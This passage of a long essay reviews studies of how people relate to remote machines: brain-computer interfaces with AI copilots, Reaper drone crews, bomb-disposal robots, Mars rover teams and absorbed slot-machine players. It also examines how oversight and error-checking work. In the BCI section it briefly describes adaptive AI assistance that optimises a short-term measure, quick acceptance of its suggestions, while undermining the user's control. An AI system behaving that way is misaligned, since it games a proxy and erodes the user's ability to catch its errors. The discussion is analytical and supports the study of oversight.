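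This is mildly encouraging for oversight, because Nicole still suspected a fault in the system even though she felt that the arm was part of her. But the technical team identified the fault, not Nicole.

### "I did it" and "there was a wrong command"

Kögel and colleagues also noticed that users described their successes with expressions such as "I did execute" and "it was me who". When describing failures, they tended to drop the "I" and say something like "there was a wrong command". The researchers suggest that this may point to an illusion of control, in which people overestimate their influence over what happens. They also offer the simpler explanation that BCIs are new and people have no settled way of talking about them.

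The plainer explanation looks better. Walter said in the same sentence that "there was a wrong command" and that he got cross with himself, so the missing "I" can't mean that he was disowning the error. Claiming successes and disowning failures is also closer to what psychologists call a self-serving bias than to an illusion of control, because someone with that illusion should overestimate his part in failures too. If the software caused some of the errors for which Walter and Wolfgang blamed themselves, their self-blame would be the clearest example of the illusion in these interviews.

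We can't tell whether it did, because Kögel and colleagues worked from transcripts and field notes and did not compare the users' accounts with records of what the devices had done. Walter's estimate that the system carried out his command about 95% of the time was his impression. The users also had reasons to think well of the research. Several valued being part of a team, and when Nicole's study ended, she missed her co-workers even more than the arm.

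The nine interviews show that a person can call a robot arm her own and blame the technology for its errors, and that another can blame himself without calling anything his own. Self-blame is therefore not a reliable sign of embodiment. Nine interviews are too few to show how common either pattern is, and a larger study might still find that people who embody their devices blame themselves somewhat more often. The interviews also can't show that implants make people more critical of the machine, because Nicole and Neil differed from Walter and Wolfgang in their task and training as well as in their device.

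### Does the feeling go with better control?

Juliano and colleagues tested this with their virtual wrist. Twelve healthy volunteers each made 30 attempts to move it to a target while watching a monitor and 30 while wearing a virtual-reality headset. They succeeded on 81% of attempts with the monitor and 83% with the headset, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Their average embodiment score, however, rose from 4.7 out of 10 with the monitor to 5.4 with the headset. The increase came mostly from ratings of being in the virtual environment, which Juliano and colleagues count as part of embodiment. Those ratings rose from 3.6 to 5.4, while ratings of the virtual arm as an extension of their own arm stayed at 5.4. A separate questionnaire on presence showed no significant difference between the headset and the monitor.

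With the headset, volunteers who reported more embodiment also succeeded more often, and their embodiment scores accounted for about 40% of the variation in success. There was no such link with the monitor. The headset result conflicts with Falcone and colleagues' experiments on robot hands and arms, in which people who felt more embodied did no better than others.

Juliano and colleagues hope that stronger embodiment will help patients to control a BCI, but they say that their data can't establish cause. Successful control could well strengthen embodiment instead. After each attempt, the volunteers heard a sound that indicated whether they had succeeded, and they rated their embodiment only afterwards. Someone who has just heard a long run of success tones has good reason to feel that she controls the arm. Karl said in his interview that because the success rate was high, he felt that he,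 not the computer, was carrying out the action.

### When an AI finishes the movement

If success produces the feeling, then software that raises the success rate should strengthen it, even when the success is partly the software's doing. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), a news release, describes one such system, a scalp BCI with an AI "co-pilot" that infers what the user is trying to do and helps to complete it. This is feasible because many everyday actions have a goal and follow a predictable pattern, as Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* notes. For example, a hand that moves towards a cup is probably going to pick it up.

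*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, describes the system's several layers. A neural network extracts patterns from the brain signals. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, then combines each new reading with a prediction based on the movement so far. The decoder also adapts to the user as she works. The copilot adds its help on top of these layers, so even "unassisted" movement, made without the copilot, depends a good deal on software.

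With the copilot, healthy participants hit targets with a cursor 2.1 times as fast as without it, and a paralysed participant 3.9 times as fast. The paralysed participant also used a robot arm to pick up and move blocks, succeeding 93% of the time with the copilot and never without it.

The participant may still have contributed by choosing the goal, as a taxi passenger does. But 93% is a joint score for the person and the copilot, and comparing it with the unassisted score shows only that the copilot was necessary. Measuring the participant's share would also require feeding the copilot meaningless signals in place of brain activity and counting how many blocks it moved.

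Can users tell how much help they are getting? The most direct evidence comes from a robot arm with a joystick. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide the arm towards objects while software blended their commands with its own:

*output* = α × *robot's command* + (1 − α) × *user's command*

At α = 0 the user steers alone, and at α = 1 the software steers alone. Suppose the user pushes the joystick straight ahead when the object is directly to her left. The arm moves about 18 degrees to the left of where she is pushing if α is 0.25, and about 72 degrees to the left if α is 0.75. The blend affects only the direction. Even at α = 1, the arm stays still until she pushes the joystick, and her push sets its speed, so she still experiences making it move.

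In one part of the study, the volunteers repeatedly reached for a small can of tomato paste without knowing the value of α. More help from the software improved their performance and lowered their ratings of agency. They evidently registered the help to some degree, though a lower average rating doesn't mean that a given user could say how much of a movement was hers. However, Collier and colleagues cite several experiments outside robotics in which more automation increased the sense of agency.

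Some people mind losing control even when the help works. In an earlier study that Collier and colleagues describe, people with spinal cord injuries spent three weeks with a robot arm that they could steer by hand or leave to run itself. The automatic mode took much less effort, but on average they were more satisfied when they steered the arm themselves.

A BCI user may find it harder than a joystick user to notice the assistance. Collier's volunteers could feel their hand pushing one way and see the arm going another, but a paralysed user has no moving hand to compare with the arm. She knows her goal, and if the arm reaches it by a slightly different route, she may conclude, as Karl did, that she was the one acting. So assistance could weaken the sense of agency in joystick users and strengthen it in some BCI users.

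Collier and colleagues propose a live measure that would run into the same difficulty. They suggest tracking the angle between the user's command and the robot's movement, as a warning that her sense of agency may be slipping. A joystick records her command directly, but a BCI's decoder estimates it, so with a BCI the angle would measure how far one program's output differs from another's.

Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, proposes a better comparison. Experimenters would keep the decoded brain signal the same and change only the assistance, for instance by comparing no help, automatic completion, and completion that accounts for the decoder's uncertainty. Any difference in the results would then come from the assistance. Experimenters could also withdraw the help gradually to see what the user can still do. The article is a perspective without data of its own,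 but it cites Douglas and colleagues' 2026 comparison of brain-controlled robots with different levels of automation. More automation reduced workload, while shared control better preserved reliability and the user's agency, particularly when the brain signals were hard to decode.

Nagarajan's main worry is that assistance that keeps adapting may improve a short-term measure of performance while undermining a longer-term goal set in advance, such as keeping the user in control. Nagarajan calls this "neuroadaptive overfitting". For example, a program might treat quick acceptance of its suggestions as a sign of success. A user who accepts them without checking would then train it to make more suggestions of the same kind, including wrong ones. Nagarajan proposes that the software act at once only when the user's intention is clear and little is at stake. It would offer alternatives when uncertain,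 and ask for confirmation or hand back control when a mistake would be serious.

Asking users about the output as they go is practical even over long periods. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) reports on a paralysed man who used an implant at home to speak and to control his computer, for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present. He produced 183,060 sentences and labelled 92% of them as at least mostly correct. When the researchers tested the system by asking him to say words shown on a screen, it got more than 99% of them right. Such a test catches errors that the user overlooks, because the experimenters know what he was supposed to say. In ordinary conversation only he knows that, so if the software produces a fluent sentence that is close to what he meant, the error is corrected only if he notices it and bothers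 to fix it.

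## Crews of Reaper aircraft and bomb-disposal robots

Unlike a brain-controlled arm, which has one user, a Reaper has a crew whose members control different parts of it. In a lecture at Gresham College in London, Antrobus (2020) explained that a Royal Air Force Reaper pilot works in a ground control station with a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator. The pilot flies the aircraft, the sensor operator handles the cameras and other equipment on board, and the coordinator keeps the crew in touch with everyone else involved. The pilot and sensor operator depend on screens and can't feel turbulence or hear hail hitting the wings.

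An autopilot can do much of the flying. When the US Air Force first used the Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, over Bosnia in the 1990s, the pilot's main job was to program the autopilot to fly from one place to the next and check that it did. But in *War Robots Don't Have Minds of Their Own* (2015), Mindell insists that the aircraft does not make decisions by itself and counts more than 150 people behind each patrol of four Predators.

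The crew also changes during a flight. According to *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds* (2026), a crew near the aircraft's base launches it, hands it over to a crew in the United States, and takes it back for the landing. An operator who came to feel that the aircraft was part of her body would have to hand it to another crew during the flight and then drive home to her family.

### "Becoming the camera"

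Cullen was a US Air Force fighter pilot when he studied these crews for his MIT doctoral thesis, *The MQ-9 Reaper remotely piloted aircraft* (2011). In 2009 and 2010 he interviewed 50 pilots, 26 sensor operators, 13 mission intelligence coordinators and eight analysts who interpret the pictures. He also watched training missions at Holloman Air Force Base. He borrowed his approach partly from cognitive anthropology, which studies how a group of people and their instruments work something out together. Black bars cover large parts of the published thesis.

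In Geographical Imaginations' *Predatory networks*, the geographer Derek Gregory discusses what Cullen calls "remote presence", which crews developed and sensor operators felt most. Sensor operators had a strong sense of being part of the machinery, to the point of "becoming the camera", and felt "transported" above the battlefield. Gregory doesn't attribute these phrases to any particular sensor operator, so it is unclear whether any of them would have put it that way.

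Feeling transported is a change in self-location, while becoming the camera sounds more like embodiment. Sensor operators were more prone to both, perhaps because they steer the camera and see the picture move, whereas a pilot may spend much of a shift watching the autopilot follow a route. However, Jackman (2023), who took industry training courses on military drones, describes in *'Manning' the 'unmanned'* both lags that interrupt the view and physical and mental strain on operators. If those lags come close to the half-second that broke the sense of agency in Abdulkarim's experiment, the feeling of being above the battlefield probably depends little on how quickly the camera responds.

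Gregory, following Cullen, gives a more social explanation. Early Predator crews had hardly any contact with anyone except a planning cell in a tent beside the control station, which they reached by telephone or through the tent flaps. Later crews flew armed aircraft and talked directly to commanders and to soldiers on the ground, by voice and in chat rooms. They could see what their actions did and adjust. Gregory presents remote presence as a consequence of these changes. If he is right, crews felt present partly because people on the battlefield answered them and relied on them, which no rubber-hand experiment reproduces.

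Mindell, who supervised Cullen's thesis, agrees that operators' experience comes as much from social relationships as from the machinery. He writes that Predator pilots "feel deeply present on the battlefield", but the operator he quotes was objecting to comparisons with video games: "This stuff is real. I'm taking real lives." This is a statement about responsibility, which someone could make while aware that he was in Nevada, not on the battlefield.

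In a report that NASA researchers collected, another remote pilot describes using a movable camera around the time of landing to check that the aircraft is clear to turn. Sometimes the sensor operator moves the camera, which makes the aircraft look as if it is turning when it isn't. "So I have to concentrate and make sure I don't respond," he said. NASA's reports come from pilots of remotely piloted aircraft in general, but any crew that shares a movable camera could have this problem. A sensor operator who feels at one with the camera may be doing the job well, but a pilot who feels the same might correct a turn that isn't happening.

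### A squadron changes its vocabulary

Crews also had professional reasons to talk as if they were in the air. According to Cullen, the 42nd Attack Squadron, a Reaper unit, adopted the language of fighter crews to draw attention to the Reaper's weapons and to make its own crews more assertive. Its sensor operators stopped "operating a sensor ball" and began to "fly" a "targeting pod". The squadron also renamed the mission intelligence coordinator an "intelligence crewmember".

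A sensor operator who says she flies the pod may simply be using the word her squadron taught her. The people around Nicole likewise influenced how she spoke of her robot arm, but she also said it felt like part of her.

The crews' words mattered because other people doubted that this was real flying or real war. For *24/7*, Elish (2018) did fieldwork over fourteen months between 2010 and 2015 among people involved in Air Force drone operations. She found that pilots and commanders presented the work as meaningful and honourable military service at a time when it increasingly resembled a civilian job. Someone in that position who says "I was there" is partly claiming status.

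Mindell writes that the identities of the aircraft and of their pilots evolved together as both struggled for recognition. This could lead pilots to identify with the machine without any bodily illusion. If the public regards the Reaper as a toy, it also regards the pilot as someone who plays with toys. The pilot therefore has a stake in the aircraft's reputation and might be slow to admit its faults.

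Professional pride can also make people ask more questions, because crew members who see themselves as making decisions have more reason to question what others tell them or what they see on a screen. Early Predator crews had so little discretion that Cullen calls them "a passive source of data". They and their commanders pushed for a larger part in assessing threats and informing decisions. In a passage quoted by Geographical Imaginations, Cullen says they wanted a dialogue they could "anticipate, understand, and evaluate".

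Cullen argues that trust in automation, along with experience, skill and social interaction, shaped the crews, their practices and their machines. This is a claim about how a whole organisation developed. A pilot could still have trusted the autopilot more or less than its reliability justified, and checking this would require a record of the autopilot's failures.

### Closeness to the people on the screen

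Much of what crews say about closeness concerns the people they watch rather than the aircraft. Reaper crews may be on a different continent from their targets, but Lee argues that their visual, emotional and psychological distance from them is closer to that of First World War aircrew. Antrobus points to the time crews spend watching. A Reaper can stay over the same place for hours, and its crew may return for days or weeks, becoming familiar with people in a way that the crew of a passing jet would not.

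Lee (2019), in *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations*, quotes a sensor operator called Zara. She recalled a man who had been sick because he was scared. Her crew then received permission to use a missile against him. She thought what his side was doing was "horrendous", but added that "they still must get scared", and said the strike would stay with her forever.

Ross, a mission intelligence coordinator, was watching an American Marine through a camera 20,000 feet up when an explosion killed the Marine. Ross knew of the death before the Marine's family did. He asked himself, "What did I miss? What could I have done to have stopped it?"

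Neither of them is describing a bond with a machine. Ross was close to the scene and had no control over it, and Lee lists his reaction under "powerlessness". So an operator can feel intensely present while having almost no control. Ross also questions his own attention, not whether the picture was good enough to show a hidden bomb. It would be unfair to call that over-trust, since the picture may have been clear. But anyone checking whether the picture was too poor would have to look at the recording, because Ross would probably feel just as guilty either way.

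Interviews are also hard to compare with each other. Jevglevskaja and Galliott (2019) warn that personal testimony is subjective and needs context, though they think that several accounts together give a more balanced picture. That works only if the accounts don't all share the same bias. Jackman complains that some researchers who study drone crews say little about how they got access, and mentions one study that found operators through professional networking sites. Cullen and Campo had the advantage of being Air Force pilots. Campo, a lieutenant colonel with experience on both the Predator and the Reaper, interviewed crews at numerous wings. People may be franker about technical matters with a fellow officer, but also more careful about the reputation of the service.

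### Robots named after dogs and girlfriends

Bomb-disposal robots are small remote-controlled vehicles that inspect or disarm explosives so that people can stay further away. For *The Quiet Professional* (2013), Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel about working with the robots. Twenty-two were men, fifteen were in the Army, and on average they had served for 13 years. Carpenter recruited them through colleagues, flyers and social networking sites, and the US military publishes too few figures to tell how typical they were.

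Carpenter asked the operators twice what a robot is, first in a questionnaire and then at the end of the interview. In the questionnaire, every operator used some combination of "tool", "device", "machine" and "mechanical". Yet when they talked about their work, some described the robot as an extension of themselves, and some as rather like a person or an animal. Carpenter calls this the "Robot Accommodation Dilemma", in which operators know that the robot is mechanical but still have to find a way of relating to it.

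University of Washington Magazine's *Soldiers, robots share a bond, researcher says* also reports that operators commonly dressed up their robots and named them after dogs, girlfriends or wives. It does not distinguish this from seeing the robot as an extension of oneself, but the two are almost opposites. A man who names a robot after his wife is treating it as someone else, even if only as a joke. In Lee and See's sense of the word, he can trust someone else but can hardly trust an extension of himself. In Center for the Study of the Drone's *The Professor of Robot Love*, Carpenter compares putting a sense of self into a robot to using a video game avatar, which had felt to her like an extension of herself.

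The technicians identified strongly with their profession. One sergeant started training in a group of 30, of whom three graduated. Another interviewee said of anyone in explosive ordnance disposal (EOD), "If they're wearing an EOD patch, they're your family." But Carpenter found that the technicians rarely expected of their robots what they expected of good teammates.

Professional identity seems to tie Reaper crews to their aircraft but not bomb technicians to their robots, possibly because technicians can still do their job without a robot, though at greater risk, while Reaper pilots can't do theirs without the aircraft. This is only a guess, since Cullen and Carpenter asked different questions of different people.

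The technicians also described a kind of absorption in which, Carpenter says, they needed to concentrate to an almost "hyper-aware" degree. They put fear aside until later, and one said he tended to feel the stress only after a job was over. This doesn't look much like losing oneself in a task, since someone can shut out a great deal in this way and still pay close attention to the equipment.

PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) reports that the operators showed a kind of empathy towards their robots and were angry about losing one. Their anger alone doesn't show that attachment changed their decisions, because we would expect people to be angry about losing an important tool, particularly if one of them might have to approach the next bomb in person.

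The "could" in the headline is important. Carpenter's thesis starts from the possibility that attachment affects decisions, and the university magazine describes this as something she still wanted to determine. That would require comparing what operators do, for example whether they wait longer before sending a robot they have named towards a suspected bomb than before sending an unfamiliar one. If such a delay put people at risk, it would be a harm caused by attachment, but affectionate nicknames alone are no evidence of that harm.

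### Which errors come to light

In these interviews, the technicians were sometimes frustrated by what their robots could do, and they stressed the importance of knowing the robots' capabilities and limitations, as Louca's remote-arm operators did. Nothing in the interviews suggests that they trusted the robots blindly, but people can hold sensible views about a machine and still overlook its mistakes.

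Watching people at work, as Cullen did, gives more direct evidence of their behaviour than their own accounts do. An observer can see a sensor operator query a reading, but can't count the faults that everyone in the room missed, including the observer, unless someone planted them or finds them in a log afterwards.

A presentation from ASASI (2021), a society of air-safety investigators, quotes a remote pilot's report of his own error. He meant to lower the landing gear but pressed a red emergency button that turned off the stability augmentation system, which helps keep the aircraft steady. The aircraft banked 20 degrees and its nose dropped five degrees, which alerted him to the mistake, and he recovered. He explained that he had developed "muscle memory" for that button. He could press it without thinking, and people usually admire that kind of familiarity in a skilled user of a tool.

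The same presentation describes a problem with no such warning. A remotely piloted aircraft carries a stored flight plan, the lost-link mission, which it follows if the radio link fails. The crew has to keep that plan up to date. If they forget, everything looks normal until the link drops. The aircraft may then follow a route that made sense earlier in the flight, a form of what engineers call "automation surprise". A pilot who feels present above the battlefield is no more likely to catch this than one who feels that she is sitting in a metal box in the desert, and may be less likely to if the view holds her attention. A reminder to check the plan would help.

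Error reports are also incomplete, because pilots can report only what they noticed. If a crew forgets to update the plan and the link never fails, the mistake may go unnoticed and unreported.

Someone who isn't driving the robot may see a problem that the driver has missed. Bomb-disposal teams encourage members to tell their leader what they think during a job, on the assumption that each of them is an expert. A Reaper's pilot and sensor operator can also check each other, although one can mislead the other, as in the case of the pilot who had to ignore a swinging camera.

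## Scientists and engineers of the Mars rovers

The people who ran NASA's Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity spoke of being on Mars, and a few said they felt the rovers' mechanical faults in their own joints. They spoke this way even though they waited hours to see what their instructions had done, and many of them never wrote a command. A Reaper's sensor operator, by contrast, sees the picture move when she turns the camera.

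Spirit and Opportunity landed on opposite sides of Mars in January 2004. NASA expected each to last 90 Martian days, or sols, each about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day. Spirit stopped transmitting in 2010, and Opportunity's mission lasted until 2018.

### One set of commands a day

*A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009) reports that a signal to a rover took between 6 and 44 minutes round trip. With that delay, nobody could steer with a joystick. Instead, the team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California normally sent each rover one sequence of commands per sol, or Martian day. The rover carried out the sequence in daylight, sent back pictures and readings in the afternoon, and went to sleep. The team studied the results and wrote the next sequence during the Martian night.

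Scientists chose the rocks to examine and the instruments to use. Engineers worked out how the rover's wheels and arm should move, and wrote the commands. In *Mars Exploration Rover (MER)*, Clancey (2009) compares the engineers to a car's builders, mechanics and chauffeurs, while the scientists indicate where they want to go. Much of the talk about merging with the rovers came from the scientists.

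### "Two boots on the ground"

William Clancey, a computer scientist at NASA, observed the science teams in 2004 and later interviewed six of their members. One described the daily decision as whether "we" were going to go or stay here. James Rice, a planetary geologist, said he put himself in the scene "with two boots on the ground". He said of the rover, "it has morphed into us, or we've morphed into it." Nathalie Cabrol, another planetary geologist, suggested the word "symbiosis". She had noticed colleagues turning their heads, without realising it, when they talked about getting a picture "behind us".

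Saying "we" is weak evidence of anything unusual. A woman in a restaurant can say "I'm parked round the corner" without feeling that she is in the car. The scientists also had a reason to talk this way, because none of them could take individual credit for a discovery. Clancey thinks identifying with the rover made this easier to bear.

Their gestures are harder to explain away. The sociologist Janet Vertesi spent more than two years with the team for *Seeing like a Rover* (2012). *Distributed Cognition and the Experience of Presence in the Mars Exploration Rover* (Chiappe and Vervaeke, 2021) describes some of what she saw. A camera operator held her hands up to her head, as if they were the rover's two panoramic cameras, and turned at the waist to work out how the rover would have to move its arm. Scientists raised an upper arm to shoulder height, let the forearm hang with the fist pointing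 at the ground, and then moved the arm only in ways the rover's arm could move. There was a correct way to do this, and team members could recognise each other by it.

These gestures helped people think and marked who belonged to the team. Someone could use them for either purpose without feeling that the rover was part of her. But in a passage quoted in The Space Review's *Seeing Like A Rover*, Vertesi describes coming to feel "a kind of posture or stiffness" that went with each rover's faults, such as Spirit's stuck wheel and Opportunity's stiff shoulder joint.

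Two scientists told Vertesi stranger stories, in which their own injuries seemed to match Spirit's faults. One was gardening when a wrist suddenly seized up, then learned at the planning meeting that Spirit's right front wheel was stuck. The other broke a toe right before one of Spirit's wheels broke, and wondered, laughing, whether this was "kind of sympathetic". Sympathy can't explain either injury, because both happened before the scientists knew of the faults. In a team this large, over several years, some injuries will match a rover's faults by chance. Vertesi's stiffness is better evidence of sympathy because she knew what was wrong with the rovers, although she had also spent a long time among people who acted those faults out.

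Stephen Pyne, who has also written about exploration, does not accept the language of merging. In *Life among the MERtians*, his review of Clancey's later book on the mission, he calls "inhabiting the rover" a "conceit" that lets team members imagine themselves as genuine explorers. He thinks it matters too much to Clancey that people should somehow be on Mars. The two may disagree more about what to call the scientists' experience than about the experience itself, since Clancey also writes that the scientists became the rover "in fantasy" and "in a manner of speaking".

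### Presence without live control

If merging depends on immediate feedback, as the rubber hand illusion does, nobody should have felt present on Mars. Chiappe and Vervaeke cite an estimate that presence in live remote control collapses when the delay exceeds about 200 milliseconds. Light travels 60,000 kilometres in that time, so a robot can be at most 30,000 kilometres away if a command has to reach it and a picture has to come back. Mars is, on average, about 7,500 times further away than that.

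The scientists had even less to go on than this suggests, because they didn't control the rover directly and the pictures they studied usually showed the ground without the rover's tools at work on it.

Chiappe and Vervaeke explain the rover team's sense of presence with a model by Riva and Waterworth (2014). In this model, people feel present in a place when they successfully carry out their intentions there, which they can do at three levels.

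| Level | What the person intends | Usual timescale | On the rover mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-presence | A fine movement, such as adjusting the fingers around a cup | 10 to 500 milliseconds | Engineers programmed the movements and the rover carried them out, so nobody on Earth felt them |
| Core-presence | An action on an object in view, such as picking up this cup | Half a second to 3 seconds | The team decided to grind a particular rock and saw the result after the rover's next transmission |
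| Extended-presence | A longer-term goal | More than 3 seconds | The team decided to explore Victoria Crater, which is 800 metres wide |

Presence is strongest when all three levels concern the same situation. Chiappe and Vervaeke argue that the scientists had core-presence and extended-presence but no proto-presence. They also argue that the presence was collective, because the team made its decisions by open discussion and consensus. The intentions therefore belonged to the group, and no single member carried them out.

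Imagination partly took the place of feedback. Scientists acted out the rover's movements and learned to see at a glance which rocks in a photograph it could reach. Chiappe and Vervaeke think that as the scientists got better at predicting the results of their requests, the rover's body became part of their body schema. They cite two studies, though neither situation is much like waiting for a rover on another planet to respond. In one, merely imagining the use of a tool changed people's body schema. In the other, people embodied a robot despite delayed feedback and only partial control.

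The account is plausible, but it extends the model far beyond its usual timescale. Core-presence normally takes up to three seconds, and a sol is about 30,000 times as long. Chiappe and Vervaeke accept that the timescales have to be longer, but that makes it difficult to say whom the model excludes. Someone who emails instructions to a builder abroad and gets photographs back every evening also forms intentions and sees them carried out. She may feel present at the building site, or she may just feel that she has hired a builder, and the model gives us no way to determine which.

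Failures are also hard to explain on this account. If presence comes from carrying out intentions successfully, it should fade when the machine breaks down, but the most bodily reports are about a stuck wheel and a stiff joint. Chiappe and Vervaeke could reply that the team went on to form intentions that suited a damaged rover.

One of their quotations also supports their argument less than it seems to. To illustrate the team's shared presence, they quote Mindell, who quotes the words "We were all there, together, through a robot!" But when Cabrol says the same words in her interview with Clancey, she is talking about six billion people discovering a new place on another planet. Most of those people had no part in any decision, so by the model's standard they weren't present.

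Chiappe and Vervaeke acknowledge that they rely on ethnographers' interviews and on a book by Steve Squyres, the mission's principal investigator. Their account remains untested. They propose using questionnaires on presence and embodiment, as well as laboratory simulations, since rover teams are hard to recruit. A useful study would have participants rate their sense of presence every day, then compare ratings from days when the plan worked with ratings from days when it failed.

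### One planning day

A rover could stop by itself if it tilted too far, but nobody could intervene when a plan went wrong. Rover driver Scott Maxwell said in Popular Science's *Riding Along With the Mars Rover Drivers* (2012) that "there's not going to be anybody there to hit the panic button". The team therefore had to find its mistakes before sending the commands.

The main planning meeting began with what the team called the skeleton, a list of constraints such as when the rover had to recharge or communicate with Earth and how much time that left for science. Groups of scientists then proposed observations. Each group had to give a scientific reason, and anyone could object. Before closing the meeting, the chair asked each group whether it was "happy" with the plan. In the early months, about 66 people attended (Parke and Mishkin, 2005, *Best Practices in Shift Handover Communication*),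 and preparing one sol's commands took 18 hours and three shifts.

*My first day roving on Mars*, an August 2013 blog post by an engineer in training, describes a day that was supposed to be easy. Opportunity would drive towards one of two rocks and photograph its tracks from the day before. Scientists dialled in from all over the country, talked to the engineers who planned the drives, chose the rock that was easier to approach, and signed off.

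The engineers found that the drive, though only a couple of metres long, would leave the battery dangerously low. Two long observations the day before had drained the battery to 80%. They gave the rover a morning "nap" in the sun, but that wasn't enough. They kept revising the plan until it cleared the safety threshold by 0.1 amp-hours.

Meanwhile, the drive planners had started to worry about a small rock that Opportunity would have to straddle. The instrument arm hangs slightly during a drive and might hit it. The planners put a 3D simulation on the screen and turned it round to see the rock from every side. A scientist asked why they couldn't just raise the arm. "Too risky," said the lead planner, because a raised arm bobs about when the rover goes over a rock, as the trainee had just learned. They decided to drive up to the rock, stop and take more pictures.

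The shift ended two hours late. In a final walk-through of the plan, people around the room called out "check!" to confirm that it represented their part correctly.

The scientists had agreed to the plan before anyone raised either problem. Calculations of the rover's power revealed one, and engineers planning the drive found the other. Asking everyone to agree is a good way to settle what scientists want, but it can't reveal a fault that none of them is in a position to see. It may even discourage objections. Vertesi observes that the ritual reminds team members that they are all "complicit" in the plan, and few people want to be the only one of 66 to say they aren't happy. The final "check!" covers even less, since someone can confirm that her own part is correct when the plan as a whole is unwise.

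### Can people identify with a rover and still check it?

Identifying with the rover sometimes made people more careful. As winter approached, the team argued about which way to take Spirit around a rock formation called Home Plate. Rice wanted to go anticlockwise, but the team went clockwise, mainly for safety, because the rover was losing power and might get trapped in shadow. Cabrol hated to leave the most interesting rocks in the area, but she spoke of the rover's danger as her own: "If we don't get to safe haven, we're going to die."

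To "become" the rover, people had to learn its limits, including how far its arm reached, how steep a slope it could manage and how quickly it lost power. It was harder for them than for a Reaper pilot to play down their machine's faults, because they planned around those faults every day. They also acted out the rover's movements in front of colleagues, who could see if someone bent an arm in a way the rover couldn't.

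However, identifying with an explorer can make people impatient to explore. Mars and Me (2009), a rover planner's blog, describes scientists who were "awfully eager" to reach an outcrop on a day when the team had missed the start of a transmission. The missing data included the picture of the ground behind the rover, which arrived two hours later. The way forward turned out to be safe, so the delay did no harm. But a person who feels that she is standing on Mars might forget that she can't turn round to look at the ground behind her.

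The team's feeling for the terrain did not save Spirit either. In May 2009, the rover broke through the surface of what Maxwell called "very friendly terrain" and sank into soft soil. The team practised escapes with a full-size duplicate in a sandbox, but moved Spirit only 30 centimetres before winter. Ray Arvidson, one of the mission's lead scientists, responded with better measurement. His system recorded the rover's tilt and motor currents every two seconds and fed them into a computer model of how the rover moved over the ground.

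The team could feel strongly about the rover and still check its plans because most of the checks didn't require anyone to feel detached. A battery threshold, for example, was the same whether or not a planner loved Spirit. In the mission's first months, the next shift also reviewed the plan during an hour-long handover, with what Parke and Mishkin call "fresh eyes". They don't report how many errors this caught, and none of the ethnographers compared the errors noticed by people who identified strongly with the rover with those noticed by people who didn't. We therefore know that identification didn't stop the team from checking, but not whether it made the checks better or worse.

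The slow pace also helped, though the team planned faster as it gained experience. At first, planning the activities for one sol took up to four hours. By 2009, Barrett and colleagues write, the team often needed less than 45 minutes to plan as many as three sols. Popular Science reported in 2012 that the team was confident enough in Opportunity to stop testing every little command in detail. After eight years of watching how the rover responded, the team's trust may well have been calibrated, but the report would have read much the same if the team had been complacent.

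### When software plans the drive

Partway through the Spirit and Opportunity mission, engineers uploaded AutoNav, a program that let the rovers detect obstacles with their own cameras and choose a way round them. It made drives slower but freed the planners for other tasks, so they used it only on some drives. With AutoNav, nobody can approve the exact path in advance, because the rover chooses it on the way. Before a drive, engineers can check the destination and the limits at which the rover must stop, and afterwards they can examine where it went.

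For Curiosity, which landed in 2012, JPL also built OnSight, a headset program that lets team members walk through a 3D image of the terrain and see where their colleagues are looking. Most sessions lasted less than 20 minutes, and the team did most of its work on ordinary screens, probably because the pictures there were sharper. This suggests that a feeling of being on Mars was not what the team needed most.

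People remain heavily involved. Ramaswamy, Kim and Davidoff (2021), at JPL, describe hundreds of operators who must agree on a plan within a fixed time and often have to revise it. But in December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover twice drove routes that a generative AI model had planned. Engineers tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them.

An AI-planned route is in one way easier to check than an AutoNav drive, because it exists before the rover moves. Engineers can rotate it on a screen and look for a rock that might hit the arm, as they did in 2013. But a simulation includes only what they know about the ground, so they could miss a crust like the one that trapped Spirit, whether a person or an AI planned the route.

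## Slot-machine players absorbed in the game

A slot-machine player waits about four seconds for the result of a spin, while the Mars rover team waited hours to see what its commands had done. But the player chooses only when to spin and how much to bet, and the rest is chance, so she has far less control over her machine than the rover team had over theirs. Yet some players say they vanish into the machine. Psychologists have compared this state to flow, an idea they first applied to people doing difficult things well.

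### Flow, and how psychologists measure it

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who named flow, had in mind activities such as rock climbing, painting and playing an instrument. In his account, flow depends on a clear goal, immediate feedback, and a task about as hard as the person can manage. A climber wants to reach the top, can tell at once whether a foothold holds, and can choose a route that matches her ability.

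Under these conditions, her attention goes entirely to the climb. She stops thinking about herself, loses track of time, and no longer feels that her actions are separate from her awareness of them. *Hyperfocus*, a review of research on intense concentration, suggests that some of this happens because attention is limited. If the task takes most of it, little is left for tracking time or thinking about oneself.

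Psychologists usually measure flow with a questionnaire after the activity, because asking about it during the activity tends to end it. Murch, Chu and Clark (2017) found in *Measuring the Slot Machine Zone with Attentional Dual Tasks* that students who had the small extra task of watching for red squares while they gambled reported less flow than students who only gambled.

Some questionnaires, such as the Flow Short Scale, measure whether people found the task too easy or too hard. Gambling researchers have often used five statements from the Game Experience Questionnaire, which was written for video games. Players rate each one, such as "I forgot everything around me" or "I lost track of time", from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). None of the five is about skill, or about action and awareness becoming one. A slot machine offers a goal and quick results, but playing it takes no skill,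 so skill and challenge cannot be matched. A high score therefore shows that a player was absorbed, which is only part of what Csikszentmihalyi meant by flow.

Gamblers may also be describing dissociation, which includes feeling in a trance or outside oneself. In a study that Murch and colleagues cite, Wanner and colleagues (2006) asked gamblers and college athletes about their favourite activity. Both groups scored high on both flow and dissociation, but the athletes reported more flow and the gamblers reported more dissociation.

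### "I would be gone too"

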